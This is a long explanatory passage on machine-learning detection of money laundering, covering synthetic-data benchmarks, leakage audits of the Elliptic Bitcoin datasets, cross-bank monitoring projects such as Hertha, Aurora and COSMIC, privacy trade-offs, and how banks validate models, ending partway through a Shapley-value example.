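### Do simulated results carry over to a real bank?

Jensen and colleagues trained six types of model on SynthAML and tested them on both synthetic alerts and real alerts from Spar Nord. They then trained the same types of model on the bank's real alerts. All training alerts were from 2020 and all test alerts were from 2021. They measured performance by ROC-AUC.

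| Model | Trained and tested on synthetic data | Trained on synthetic, tested on real data | Trained and tested on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.641 | 0.645 | 0.748 |
| LightGBM | 0.637 | 0.631 | 0.756 |
| Random forest | 0.626 | 0.589 | 0.750 |
| Neural network | 0.573 | 0.584 | 0.665 |
| Support vector machine | 0.563 | 0.549 | 0.676 |
| Decision tree | 0.520 | 0.523 | 0.564 |

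The synthetic test was a good guide to how models trained on synthetic data would perform on real alerts. But every type of model scored higher when trained on real data, in most cases by about 0.1 or more. The same three types scored highest with either kind of training data. SynthAML could therefore have helped the bank rule out the weakest methods, but not choose between the best three, whose scores on real data differed by less than 0.01.

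The data come from one bank, and Jensen and colleagues created the synthetic alerts from all the real ones, including those from the test year. Every customer had triggered an alert, so the test does not show how well models find launderers the bank's system never flagged.

The other simulators have weaker links to real laundering. Altman and colleagues report that scatter-gather and gather-scatter patterns account for one in 21,440 transactions in their largest low-illicit dataset and about one in 21,000 at a major Italian bank. The Italian figure includes only patterns that researchers found, and appears to assume about ten transactions per pattern. Van den Beukel and colleagues say they could not check Tide's patterns against real financial data.

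A simulation is more useful for comparing methods under controlled conditions, because researchers can count every miss and change one thing at a time, as Chen and colleagues did when they disguised the laundering in AMLworld. A recall of 60% in such a test does not mean that a bank would catch 60% of its real launderers. A bank can make the simulated ordinary payments more realistic by fitting a simulator such as AMLgentex to its own records, but those records contain no labelled examples of the laundering it has missed.

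## How much of the accuracy reported on Bitcoin benchmarks survives a stricter test?

Every Bitcoin payment is public, so researchers can test models on real transactions instead of simulated ones. The best-known datasets come from Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Models often score very well on them, but audits published in 2026 found that some of these scores fall sharply under a stricter test and that others depend on information a real system would not have.

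### What the labels mean

A Bitcoin address works roughly like an account number, except that one person can create thousands. A transaction moves money from one or more input addresses to one or more output addresses.

*Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Weidele and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first dataset, Elliptic. It covers January 2016 to October 2017 in 49 snapshots, about two weeks apart. A transaction counts as illicit if its sender belongs to an illicit category, such as scams or ransomware. About 77% of the transactions have no label.

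In *Demystifying Fraudulent Transactions and Illicit Nodes in the Bitcoin Network*, Elmougy and Liu (2023) created Elliptic++ by adding 822,942 addresses to the Elliptic dataset. They label an address illicit if it took part in at least one illicit transaction, as sender or receiver. A shop that a scammer pays in bitcoin can therefore get an illicit label.

In *The Shape of Money Laundering* (2024), Bellei, Xu and colleagues built Elliptic2 by grouping addresses into clusters that probably belong to one person or organisation, then tracing chains of payments between known clusters. If money goes from a scam through unknown clusters A and B to an exchange, the piece of the network containing A and B (a subgraph) is labelled suspicious. If the money came from another exchange instead, the subgraph would be labelled licit. The receiver is legitimate in both cases, so the label depends on the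 sender.

| Dataset | Item to classify | Labelled items | Illicit or suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic | Transaction | 46,564 | 4,545 (9.8%) |
| Elliptic++ | Address | 265,354 | 14,266 (5.4%) |
| Elliptic2 | Subgraph | 121,810 | 2,763 (2.3%) |

Elliptic++ also includes the original transactions and their labels. The labels don't directly show that a payment was laundering, because a ransomware gang's transactions are labelled illicit even when the gang is only paying for web hosting.

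### Three routes of leakage

Leakage gives a model information in a test that it would not have when making a real prediction. The way researchers split the data can cause it. Suppose a ransomware gang uses 100 addresses in one month, each receiving half a bitcoin and forwarding it within an hour. A random split might put 70 of them in the training data and 30 in the test data. The model learns the gang's habits from the 70 and easily finds the other 30. A real system would have to find the gang's addresses after training on data from earlier criminals.

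Leakage can also come from features computed over an address's whole life. For example, an address might receive its first payment in March 2016 and another 400 by the end of 2017. A model judging the first payment should get the value 1 for "payments received", but it gets 401 if the feature is computed at the end of 2017. A model may use a feature observed at time t_x to predict an outcome at time t_y only if t_x < t_y.

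Finally, the same sender can appear in both training and test data. If a dark market sends money along 50 routes and 40 of them are in the training data, a model can classify the other 10 by matching them to that market. Splitting by date does not prevent this, because a market can operate for years.

### Features from the future in the original dataset

Researchers usually train on Elliptic's first 34 snapshots and test on the last 15, so the test data comes after the training data, but the features don't follow this time order. Elliptic had kept the features' exact definitions secret, but Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026), in *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, worked out 151 of the 166 by comparing the features with the public ledger.

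Only 21 of the 94 features supposed to describe the transaction itself do so. The others summarise the addresses involved, for example by the total they received or the time between their first and last transactions. Elliptic computed these summaries about a year and a half after the test period ended. They are also the same for every transaction of an address, so a model can use them to recognise an address from training and repeat its label.

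Šafář and colleagues argue that this can inflate scores but do not measure by how much. Elliptic's licence forbids them from publishing a corrected dataset, so they released a tool that builds one from the ledger.

Even with this advantage, models do badly late in the test period. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks*, Khaleghpour and McKinney (2026) trained a random forest on the first 34 snapshots. Its PR-AUC was 0.925 on snapshots 35 to 41, which they used to choose settings, and 0.537 on later snapshots. Lower prevalence (4.6% instead of 8.6%) explains part of the drop, but ROC-AUC, which does not depend on prevalence, also fell from 0.977 to 0.853, so the model's ranking became worse.

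One likely reason is the closure of a dark market at snapshot 43. Weber and colleagues found that even a random forest retrained after every snapshot with all the correct labels could not reliably find illicit transactions after the closure.

Khaleghpour and McKinney also calculated network features, such as the number of connections, using only payments up to each snapshot. Used alone, these features gave a PR-AUC of 0.049, barely above the 0.046 expected from a random ranking. Adding them to Elliptic's original features left PR-AUC at 0.537. The original features already include summaries of neighbouring transactions, so these results do not show that networks are useless.

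Leakage can also lower a score. Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, trained the same graph network with and without access to the connections and features of test-period transactions. Its F1 was 0.294 with access and 0.689 without. A random forest reached 0.821, higher than every graph network in the study. Maganti used Elliptic's original features too, so all these models still had access to information about the future.

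### How Liang and colleagues rebuilt the address features

Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, examined the addresses in Elliptic++. Elmougy and Liu had split them by their position in the file, not by date, and their random forest reached an F1 of 0.845. The audit, published in November, had to reconstruct the 55 features first because the original study described them only in words:

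1. Liang and colleagues used a public list to match 202,804 of Elliptic's 203,769 anonymised transactions to the Bitcoin ledger.
2. They retrieved the date and amounts of each transaction, and calculated how much each labelled address sent, received and paid in fees.
3. They summarised these figures for each address, for example as a total, average or maximum, and added features such as the number of transactions and the time between them.
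4. They compared the results with the published values. Every feature matched for at least 99.9% of addresses.
5. They recalculated the features for training addresses, using only transactions up to 18 March 2017, the end of the training period.

The comparison in step 4 was necessary because the descriptions could mislead. One feature was described as an address's total fees as a share of the money it moved, but values calculated that way matched the original study's for only 7.65% of addresses. Liang and colleagues found that the original study had worked out a share of the fee for each transaction and then summarised those shares. Calculating the feature this way matched 99.99% of addresses to within 1%.

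A random forest using the rebuilt whole-life features and the original split had an F1 of 0.844, almost the same as in the original study. Liang and colleagues then trained on addresses that first appeared in the first 34 snapshots and tested on addresses that first appeared later.

| Split | Features | Random forest, precision | Random forest, recall | Random forest, F1 | Logistic regression, F1 |
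|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the file | Published | 91.6% | 78.7% | 0.846 | 0.110 |
| Time-ordered | Published | 38.1% | 19.6% | 0.257 | 0.288 |
| Time-ordered | Rebuilt, with cutoff | 40.7% | 22.8% | 0.291 | 0.285 |

In the original test, the random forest missed 21% of illicit addresses. In the strictest test, it missed 77% (about 3,800 of 4,889) and did no better than logistic regression.

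The split accounts for the entire drop. Removing future information changed the features of only 1.45% of training addresses, because most addresses were active too briefly to have a later history. F1 rose by 0.034 after this change, but the rise may be chance, because F1 varied by about that much between runs on the published features.

Liang and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy largely to leakage. But the time-ordered test also measures how well the model handles changes in criminal behaviour, including the dark market's closure. A model can handle these changes badly even if its original test had no leakage, so the drop of 0.555 combines both effects. Whatever the cause, the score of 0.846 poorly predicted how well the model would find new addresses.

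The 0.291 may also be too low, because Liang and colleagues stayed close to the original study by using default settings, no class weights and a threshold of 0.5, which is often too high for rare cases. They did not report PR-AUC, so it is unclear how much a better threshold would help. But the model also had an advantage, because the features of test addresses covered activity up to the end of the test period. The result therefore does not show whether the model could flag an address soon after its first payment.

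### Recognising the sender in Elliptic2

Uddin (2026), in *Who Sent It or How It Moved?*, asked whether models learn how laundering works or only who sent the money. Bellei and colleagues reported a best PR-AUC of 0.208 on Elliptic2 in 2024. RevClassify, a method from *Identifying Money Laundering Subgraphs on the Blockchain* (2024), raised this to 0.97 by describing each subgraph through its senders and receivers.

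Uddin's November audit compared such models with a simple lookup. The lookup scores each sender by the share of its subgraphs in the training data that were suspicious. If 9 of a sender's 10 subgraphs were suspicious, its score is roughly 90%, with an adjustment for small numbers. A new subgraph gets the score of its highest-scoring sender. The lookup ignores amounts, timing and the structure of the subgraph.

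It worked almost as well as gradient boosting with 456 features, because 91% of suspicious test subgraphs had a sender that had already fed a suspicious subgraph in training. Uddin then created a stricter split that kept subgraphs with the same sender in the same set. Separating every sender was impractical because the ten busiest are connected to 46% of all subgraphs, so Uddin allowed 179 large senders to appear in both the training and test sets, provided that fewer than half of their subgraphs were suspicious. Under this split, the share of suspicious test subgraphs whose sender had already fed a suspicious subgraph in training fell from 91% to 6.5%.

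| Method | PR-AUC, random split | PR-AUC, senders held out |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| Lookup of past senders | 0.954 | 0.413 |
| Share of senders not seen in training | 0.084 | 0.462 |
| Gradient boosting, all features | 0.975 | 0.746 |
| Gradient boosting, sender features only | 0.969 | 0.749 |
| Gradient boosting, no sender information | 0.619 | 0.186 |
| Uddin's version of RevClassify | 0.966 | 0.623 |

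On new senders, the model did as well with the sender's features alone as with all the features. It had apparently learned what kinds of clusters tend to be criminal, which can help find criminals it has not seen before. But Bellei and colleagues created Elliptic2 to test whether laundering can be detected from its "shape". Without information about the sender, the model's PR-AUC was only 0.186, though this is nearly six times the score of a random ranking, so the shape does help somewhat.

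The stricter split introduced its own shortcut. Legitimate subgraphs often receive money from large services that appear in both the training and test data, while most suspicious subgraphs in the test data have new senders. Scoring each subgraph only by how many of its senders are new gives a PR-AUC of 0.462, so the full model's 0.746 is less impressive than it looks next to random ranking.

Holding out more senders did not solve this problem. In another split, no suspicious test subgraph had a sender from the training data, but the lookup still reached 0.866. It gave unknown senders an average score and known legitimate services a lower one, which was enough to separate most cases.

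Buu and Kim found a similar drop with a different model and split. Uddin reports that Buu and Kim's detector scored 0.966 in a test where 97% of subgraphs shared at least one participant with the training data, but 0.673 when the training and test data shared no participants.

The full model's PR-AUC varied widely around these averages, from about 3 to 78 times the prevalence across Uddin's 20 splits with held-out senders. The score depended on which large criminal senders were in the test. Differences in prevalence between splits explain some of this range, since PR-AUC can reach 78 times the prevalence only if at most 1.3% of test subgraphs are suspicious. Still, the same model could look excellent or nearly useless if tested on only one split.

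### Almost no sender shortcut in Elliptic++ transactions

Uddin ran a similar test on the transactions in Elliptic++, whose labels also depend on the sender. A model that used only the sending addresses' past labels had a PR-AUC of 0.340, compared with 0.986 for one that used the transaction features. Adding the sender's history to those features raised PR-AUC by less than 0.004.

The difference lies in how often senders recur. In Elliptic2, a sender is a whole cluster, and a large exchange can feed thousands of subgraphs. In Elliptic++, a sender is a single address, which people often use only once or a few times. With a random split, only 47% of test transactions had a sending address that also appeared as a sender in training.

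When Uddin held out the sending addresses, sender history became useless, but the transaction features still gave an average PR-AUC of 0.892. The results again depended on the split. Three of the five splits scored between 0.974 and 0.981, and the other two scored 0.775 and 0.750. Uddin did not establish why those two were so much lower.

The test prevents a model from simply recognising past senders, but it does not rule out every form of leakage. Uddin did not group addresses by owner, so a criminal with several addresses could still appear in both training and test data. Uddin also describes the 93 "local" features as free of address information, although Šafář and colleagues had shown that most of them summarise addresses and include data from after the test period. The PR-AUC of 0.883 that these features reached with new senders is therefore weak evidence that a transaction's own characteristics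 reveal a new criminal.

### Do the two audits of Elliptic++ contradict each other?

Liang and colleagues found that a strong result on Elliptic++ mostly disappeared, while Uddin found that another largely survived. The audits tested different things:

| | Liang and colleagues | Uddin |
|---|---|---|
| Item classified | Address | Transaction |
| Main features | 55 summaries of an address's activity within the dataset | About 180 features of the transaction, its neighbours and its addresses |
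| Measure | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | PR-AUC |
| Original or random split | 0.846 | 0.986 |
| Time-ordered split | 0.291 | 0.808 |
| Sending addresses held out | Not tested | 0.892 |

Uddin's split holds out senders but still mixes time periods, so a model can learn what illicit transactions looked like in the same weeks as the test. Unlike the time-ordered split, it doesn't test how well the model works on later transactions. The labels also differ, because an address can be labeled illicit merely for receiving money from a criminal.

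The audits agree where they overlap most. Uddin also classified transactions using only summaries of the sending addresses, similar to the features that Liang and colleagues rebuilt. PR-AUC fell from 0.956 with a random split to 0.379 with a time-ordered one. Summaries of address activity seem to work well within a period but poorly in a later one. Uddin's main model had many more features, some of which contained information from the future, so its score of 0.808 does not show that detecting new illicit transactions is easy.

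### What a sound test needs

According to Liang and colleagues, Google Scholar listed 1,154 citations of the original Elliptic study and 205 of Elliptic++ in October 2026. Not all of these works report model scores, but those that do may need new tests. The audits suggest these checks:

- **Order by time.** Researchers should train on earlier cases and test on later ones. They should calculate each feature as it stood at the moment of prediction, and use only training data to scale the features.
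- **Separate the participants.** A second test should keep people or organisations from the training data out of the test. Šafář and colleagues also require that no address connect the two sets through neighbouring transactions.
- **Compare with simple shortcuts.** A useful model should clearly beat a lookup of past senders. If some senders appear on both sides of the split, it should also beat a score based on which senders are new.
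- **Remove the sender.** Testing a model with and without sender information shows how much it has learned from the payments themselves.
- **Repeat the test.** Results from several splits and time periods show whether a good average depends on a few large criminals or an easy month.

Researchers should also tune simple models as carefully as the new one, and state the prevalence in each test.

### Does this apply to banks?

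The size of these drops is weak evidence about banks, because all the data come from Bitcoin. Uddin makes no claim about bank networks. Banks have their customers' names and occupations, while a Bitcoin model often has only amounts, times and connections. Banks' labels also come mainly from reviewing alerts rather than from assigning each sender to a category.

Leakage can still occur in the same ways in a bank's tests. The Indian money-mule study, for example, did not split its data by date. OCBC and Fremtind did test their models on later cases, which avoids the most damaging problem in the Elliptic++ address test.

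The shortcut of recognising identities may help a model more at a bank than in Elliptic++, because bank customers keep their accounts for years and can trigger many alerts. For example, if a customer has ten alerts that led to SARs and eight are in the training data, a model could recognise the customer in the other two. This can be useful, since a bank wants to know when a previously reported customer behaves suspiciously again. But high recall on such cases does not show that the model can find a launderer whom the bank has never suspected. To measure that, the bank would have to report recall separately for customers with no earlier alerts or SARs.

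## Do banks miss less when payments are analysed across institutions?

A bank may never suspect a launderer because the payments that would reveal the scheme pass through other banks. Suppose A, B and C each have an account at a different bank. On Monday A pays B €9,400, on Tuesday B pays C €9,200, and on Wednesday C pays A €9,000.

| Bank | What the bank sees | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
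| A's bank | A pays out €9,400 and receives €9,000 from someone else two days later | A bought a car and sold the old one |
| B's bank | B receives €9,400 and pays out €9,200 the next day | B sold a motorbike and paid a builder |
| C's bank | C receives €9,200 and pays out €9,000 the next day | C received an inheritance and repaid a loan |

When money moves in a circle through accounts at three banks, each bank knows who is on the other side of a payment, but not what that person does with the money next. Only someone who sees all three payments can tell that the money went in a circle. The operator of the payment system that connects the banks could see them all, and so could a joint body that received data from all three banks.

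### Project Hertha: a risk score from the payment system

*Project Hertha* tested how much a payment system operator could help banks detect money laundering. The Bank of England ran the experiment jointly with the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and the Hub published the results in June 2025.

The project team simulated a year of retail payments in the United Kingdom, with 308 million transactions and 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks. A model trained on anonymised bank data generated the ordinary payments. The team then added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports and expert advice. About 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions were illicit.

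In the experiment, a bank could see everything its own customers did, including cash deposits, but nothing that happened at other banks. For payments between any of the banks, the operator saw only the time, amount and purpose, and codes in place of the sender's and receiver's identities.

The team compared three arrangements, all using gradient boosting:

1. Each bank scored its customers using only its own data. This was the baseline.
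2. The operator scored accounts using only the payment system's data.
3. Each bank added the operator's score to its own model as an extra feature, and the model learned from past cases when to rely on it.

The team trained the models on seven typologies in the first nine months of data, then tested them on the last three months, using those seven typologies and three left out of training. Every arrangement flagged the 1% of accounts with the highest scores. The table shows the share of illicit accounts found.

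| Typologies | Banks alone | Operator alone | Banks with the operator's score | Gain over banks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven familiar | 52% | 48% | 57% | 9% |
| Three unfamiliar | 33% | 31% | 41% | 26% |
| All ten | 44% | 39% | 49% | 12% |

The gains in the last column are percentages of what the banks had already found. Out of 1,000 illicit accounts, banks would find about 440 on their own and about 50 more with the operator's score. The number they miss would fall from about 560 to 510, a drop of only 9%. For unfamiliar typologies, the 26% gain means finding about 80 more accounts per 1,000, and the banks would still miss about 590.

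False alarms also fell, because the number of alerts stayed the same and more of them were correct. But if the prevalence were 0.1% instead of 1%, the same recall and number of alerts would give a precision of only about 5%.

### Which schemes gained most?

The operator's score helped most with schemes that used many accounts in the same payment system, including a gather-scatter scheme, a fan-out and a fan-in. The BIS Innovation Hub reports that detection accuracy doubled for some schemes. The operator did much worse on schemes with few accounts that mixed electronic payments with cash or large-value transfers, because some of the transactions took place outside its system. For example, if C had withdrawn the €9,000 and handed it to A in cash, the operator would have seen a chain instead of a circle.

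The results also depended on how banks used the operator's score. Relying on it alone was worse than ignoring it, because the operator lacked information about the customers. Taking the higher of the bank's and the operator's scores worked less well than letting each bank's model learn when the operator's score was useful.

Many laundering schemes rely on companies, but the simulation contained no business accounts, so the result is weak evidence about networks like the jewellery companies at TD Bank. The size of the gain also depends on how often the designers planted schemes that crossed several banks.

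### The role of labels and explanations

The operator's model found 39% of illicit accounts when trained on labelled cases, while an isolation forest, which used no labels, found 6%. For the three unfamiliar typologies, the figures were 31% and 5%, so the model evidently learned something about laundering in general from examples of other schemes. Of the accounts flagged without labels, 92% to 95% were false alarms.

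A real operator would not start with such labels. It doesn't investigate customers, so it would depend on banks to report which flagged accounts turned out to be suspicious. The Hub recommends continuous feedback from banks, and suggests using past reports, synthetic cases or police intelligence to start with. But a model trained on past reports would tend to miss the same kinds of laundering that the banks missed. The simulation avoided this problem for the seven familiar typologies because its designers knew which accounts were illicit.

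Banks would also need an explanation of each score. An analyst at B's bank sees only one ordinary sale and one ordinary purchase in B's account, and may close a correct alert. The Hub suggests telling the bank which typology the model flagged, which features raised the score and which other banks are involved. It did not test whether this improves analysts' decisions.

The model that performed best on unfamiliar typologies, a transformer that read the transactions directly, was also harder to explain. When it replaced gradient boosting, PR-AUC for banks that used the operator's score rose from 0.15 to 0.24 on unfamiliar typologies, but only from 0.50 to 0.53 on all typologies.

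### Why did Project Aurora report a much larger gain?

An earlier experiment, the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora*, concluded in 2023 that analysing payments across institutions could detect up to three times as much laundering and cut false alarms by up to 80%. The experiment simulated more than 155,000 accounts at 29 institutions in six countries, according to the Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*.

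The threefold gain is for joint analysis using machine learning, compared with a single bank using fixed rules. The BIS Innovation Hub also tested machine learning at single banks, so readers can separate the benefit of better models from the benefit of sharing. The figures are approximate.

| Arrangement | Launderers found | False alarms compared with rules at one bank |
|---|---|---|
| One bank, rules | up to 25% | – |
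| One bank, machine learning | more than 50% | 40% fewer |
| Payments pooled within each country | 60% | 75–80% fewer |
| Payments pooled across borders | 75% | 80% fewer |

Replacing the rules with a model more than doubled the number of launderers found, without any data sharing. Pooling payments across borders then raised the share found from just over 50% to 75%, a relative increase of less than half. Sharing mattered more for false alarms. For every 100 false alarms raised by the rules, a model at a single bank would raise 60 and a model using the pooled data would raise 20.

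Hertha's baseline already used machine learning, so its 12% measures only the benefit of the operator's score. It is comparable with Aurora's gain of up to 50% from pooling, not with the threefold figure. The remaining difference may have several causes. Aurora pooled the transactions themselves and followed money across borders, while Hertha's banks received one score per account, based on payments within one country. Aurora's best model was a graph neural network, while Hertha's 12% comes from gradient boosting. Hertha also kept the number of alerts fixed, so a model could not find more launderers just by flagging more people.

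A bank that still relies on rules could therefore gain a lot by improving its own monitoring first. But both projects used simulated criminals, so neither shows how much more laundering real banks would find. In July 2025 the Hub announced a second phase of Aurora with real-world tests.

### Federated learning

Federated learning lets banks train a shared model while each keeps its payments on its own computers. A common version works like this:

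1. A central server sends every bank the same model, which is a list of numbers called weights.
2. Each bank trains the model on its own payments and labels, which changes the weights.
3. The banks send back the changed weights, but no payments.
4. The server averages them, giving more influence to banks with more data, and sends out the new model.
5. The banks repeat the process until the model stops improving.

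If bank k has n_k of the n training examples and arrives at weights w_k, the new weights are

w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

For example, one weight might determine how much suspicion rises when money leaves an account within a day of arriving. Suppose three banks with 600,000, 300,000 and 100,000 accounts arrive at weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The shared weight is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65. The smallest bank, which may have seen hardly any laundering, benefits from the others' experience.

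But each bank still applies the model only to its own payments. B's bank cannot see that C paid A, however good the model is. The shared model is also unlikely to learn that circles are suspicious, since none of the three banks has a complete circle in its training data.

Federated learning could miss the links between launderers at different banks, and Aurora's results reflect this limit. With federated learning alone, false alarms fell by 40%, the same as when a single bank used machine learning without cooperating. The BIS Innovation Hub is less clear about the share of launderers that federated learning found, giving it as slightly below 70% in one passage and as twice the rules' result, or about 50%, in another. Pooling data across borders found a larger share than either figure. Pooling also did better in the AMLgentex simulation of 12 banks. Zheng and colleagues tested a federated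 system in December 2025 but did not separate the effect of cooperation from that of the system's other changes.

Aurora had better results with a hybrid approach, in which banks pooled their payments within each country and the countries then used federated learning to train a common model. This found about 70% of launderers and cut false alarms by more than 75%. But banks still could not use a national pool to trace a network beyond the border.

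### The Dutch attempt at joint monitoring

The best-known attempt to pool real payments was Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), which ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank founded in July 2020. According to a 2023 AML Intelligence article on TMNL's plan to admit more banks, the founders argued that laundering networks often spread over several banks, which limits what each can see. Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) reports that the banks expected a change in Dutch law to allow collective monitoring.

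In July 2024 the banks decided to wind TMNL down because its model was incompatible with the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, according to *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024). The banks said they would look for a model that could operate under the new law.

The EU regulation allows some cooperation between banks. Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) describes a new legal form, "partnerships for information sharing", as an opportunity for banks to exchange data. But Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan* points out that joint transaction monitoring may include only the transactions of high-risk customers. The Dutch government had planned to make banks share data when they check customers, but the regulation contains no such duty and generally prevents member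 states from adding their own rules on the subject. Most of the EU package applies from 2027.

### What Singapore's COSMIC platform allows

Singapore chose a narrower form of sharing. Its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), launched a platform called COSMIC in April 2024 with six large banks. According to MAS (2024), sharing is voluntary and covers three risks in commercial banking: misuse of companies and other legal entities, misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

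Banks can use COSMIC to share information about a customer only if the customer shows several warning signs and meets set thresholds, so the platform does not analyse everyone's payments. For example, if a trading company's invoices don't match its shipments, its bank can ask another bank whether it has noticed similar problems. A bank that saw only B's two payments would have no reason to use the platform.

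COSMIC has produced some of the few published results from real banks. FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026), by the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, reports that in its first year the platform led to:

- 461 additional suspicious transaction reports, covering more than S$1.6 billion (about US$1.2 billion)
- the closure of 1,152 suspicious accounts
- the discovery of two suspicious networks as a direct result of sharing, and several more after further checks.

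These 461 reports covered about S$3.5 million each on average, so the platform seems to have drawn attention to large cases. But going by FATF's figures, Singapore's FIU received roughly 280,000 reports in five years, or about 56,000 a year, so 461 is less than 1% of a typical year's total. The results don't show how many of the suspicions were correct or how much laundering the banks still missed.

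FATF recommended extending COSMIC to more institutions and risks. Fintech News Singapore reported in August 2026 that MAS plans to complete an expansion within two years. In a separate trial that MAS announced in May 2026, five banks are pooling data to train models that detect scams. MLex's *Singapore central bank pilots cross-bank AI to detect scams earlier* (2026) says the trial protects the data with strict access controls and hashing, which replaces identifying details with codes.

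The United States has also encouraged banks to share more fraud data. In June 2026, FinCEN clarified that they can do so in real time (Pape, 2026, *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*). The Bank Policy Institute welcomed the clarification but wants Congress to write the legal protection for this sharing into law.

### Is the loss of privacy justified?

Joint monitoring exposes the payments of many honest people to find a few criminals. Even in Hertha's data, where laundering was fairly common, 99% of accounts were legitimate. Payments can reveal a person's illness, religion or political donations, and a central database would be a valuable target for hackers.

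Supporters reply that useful analysis does not require names. Hertha's operator worked with codes and data that payment systems already hold. Aurora went further by encrypting account identifiers in a form that still allowed calculations and adding random noise to the transaction data. In the simulation, pooling data across borders found about 75% of launderers with this protection, a modest drop from about 80% without it. Aurora's team first tried to encrypt all the data, but the resulting files were too large to process.

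These techniques reduce the risk without removing it. The BIS Innovation Hub warns that anyone with the decryption key can identify the customers again, and that an attacker could combine noisy data with outside information. Even federated learning may leak data, because others can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the changes a bank sends to the server.

Encryption also does not protect a customer whom the system wrongly suspects. A bank has to identify the person behind an alert before it can act, and if it shares a mistaken suspicion, several banks may refuse the same customer. A compliance expert quoted by The Edge Singapore says a bank should not end a relationship solely because of information from COSMIC. MAS has to balance wider sharing against this risk as it expands the platform. FATF counts the 1,152 closures as a success, but its figures do not show how many of those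 customers were honest.

The EU's restriction to high-risk customers protects most people's payments from joint monitoring. But A, B and C all look ordinary to their own banks, so their payments would stay out of the shared data until a bank had another reason to consider them high-risk.

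## What must a bank show before it relies on a model?

Before a bank uses a model to choose which customers analysts review, it has to convince its own compliance staff, and later its supervisor, that the model covers the intended risks. The Dutch Banking Association's August 2026 white paper describes how banks do this. The association represents the banks that supervisors will judge, so the paper is better evidence of what banks do than of what should satisfy a supervisor. The same applies to the financial crime guidance published by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of 12 global banks.

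### From risk assessment to feature

Dutch banks must list their laundering risks and estimate how likely and how harmful each one is. If a risk exceeds the bank's risk appetite (the level of risk it is willing to tolerate), the bank needs a control for it. The bank then works out how the risk would show up in customers' behaviour and builds features to measure this. For example, repeated cash deposits within a short time might be a sign of structuring, and a feature might be the number of deposits in seven days.

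Structuring has only a few such signs, but VAT carousel fraud, in which companies trade goods in a circle to steal sales tax, has many. A model can easily miss a version of this fraud that nobody thought to describe. The association recommends that developers ask analysts what they look for in an investigation, and ask risk and compliance staff whether the features cover every listed risk. Whether the list of signs is complete remains a matter of judgement.

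### How good overall recall can hide a gap

A model can have high recall and still miss every case of a rare typology. In one simulated dataset described in *AMLworld-Compact*, 791 illicit transfers have a typology label, and 4% of them belong to the rarest typology, "stack". A model that caught 80% of the other labelled transfers and no stacks would have a recall of 77% on labelled transfers. Another 460 illicit transfers have no typology label, so any breakdown by typology would omit them.

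A model's recall can differ greatly between typologies. *Exploring the In-Context Learning Capabilities of LLMs for Money Laundering Detection* (2025) tested how well a language model could name the patterns in simulated payments. Its recall was 81.5% for fan-ins but 53.5% for random patterns. An improvement may also help with only one typology. In *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering* (2026), information from other banks helped a model detect fan-ins but not fan-outs, because the paying account's bank already sees every payment in a fan-out.

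### Three measures for each risk

The Dutch Banking Association therefore recommends counting the features, alerts and SARs linked to each risk. The table shows these counts for an invented bank that tests a new model on last year's payments.

| Risk | Features | Features strongly related to the score | Alerts | SARs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structuring | 40 | 12 | 700 | 230 |
| Money mules | 55 | 18 | 500 | 210 |
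| Shell companies | 30 | 6 | 280 | 70 |
| Human trafficking | 4 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The number of features for a risk shows whether the model has any means of detecting it. This is most useful for rare risks, which produce too few alerts to measure. Here the model has only four features for human trafficking, and none influences the score much. That isn't always a problem, because a feature that describes rare behaviour can have little influence overall but still be decisive in a few cases.

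A long list of features doesn't prove that a model can detect a scheme. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* reports on five transactions sampled from bipartite schemes, in which one group of accounts pays another. All three models tested examined only part of the network, and the documented payments of those schemes lay outside that part.

The number of alerts for each risk shows what the model reacts to. The association treats a large number of alerts as a sign of good coverage if the bank has linked the features to the right risks. But all 700 structuring alerts could be false alarms, so the number of SARs is stronger evidence. A low number of SARs is harder to interpret because the risk may be rare.

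Bias in the labels also affects SARs per risk. If investigators confirm evasive schemes less often than standard ones, as in Abolfadl's simulation, the bank could mistake poor detection for a low risk.

### How a Shapley value divides a score

An alert often involves several risks at once. Banks can divide the alert's score among them using Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributed to the score.

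Suppose the average customer has a score of 0.05 and the café owner from the first section has 0.83. The model uses three features: cash deposits, how quickly the money leaves, and whether the recipient is new. The next table shows the expected score when only some features are fixed at the café's values and the rest are averaged over other customers.

| Features known | Expected score |
|---|---|
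| None | 0.05 |
| Cash | 0.17 |
| Fast outflow | 0.11 |
| New recipient | 0.05 |
| Cash and fast outflow | 0.59 |
| Cash and new recipient | 0.23 |
| Fast outflow and new recipient | 0.17 |
| All three | 0.83 |

Cash adds 0.12 if it comes first, but 0.66 if the model already knows the other two features. The Shapley value avoids this dependence on order by averaging the increase over all possible orders:

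| Order in which features are added | Cash | Fast outflow | New recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, outflow, recipient | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Cash, recipient, outflow | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Outflow, cash, recipient | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Outflow, recipient, cash | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
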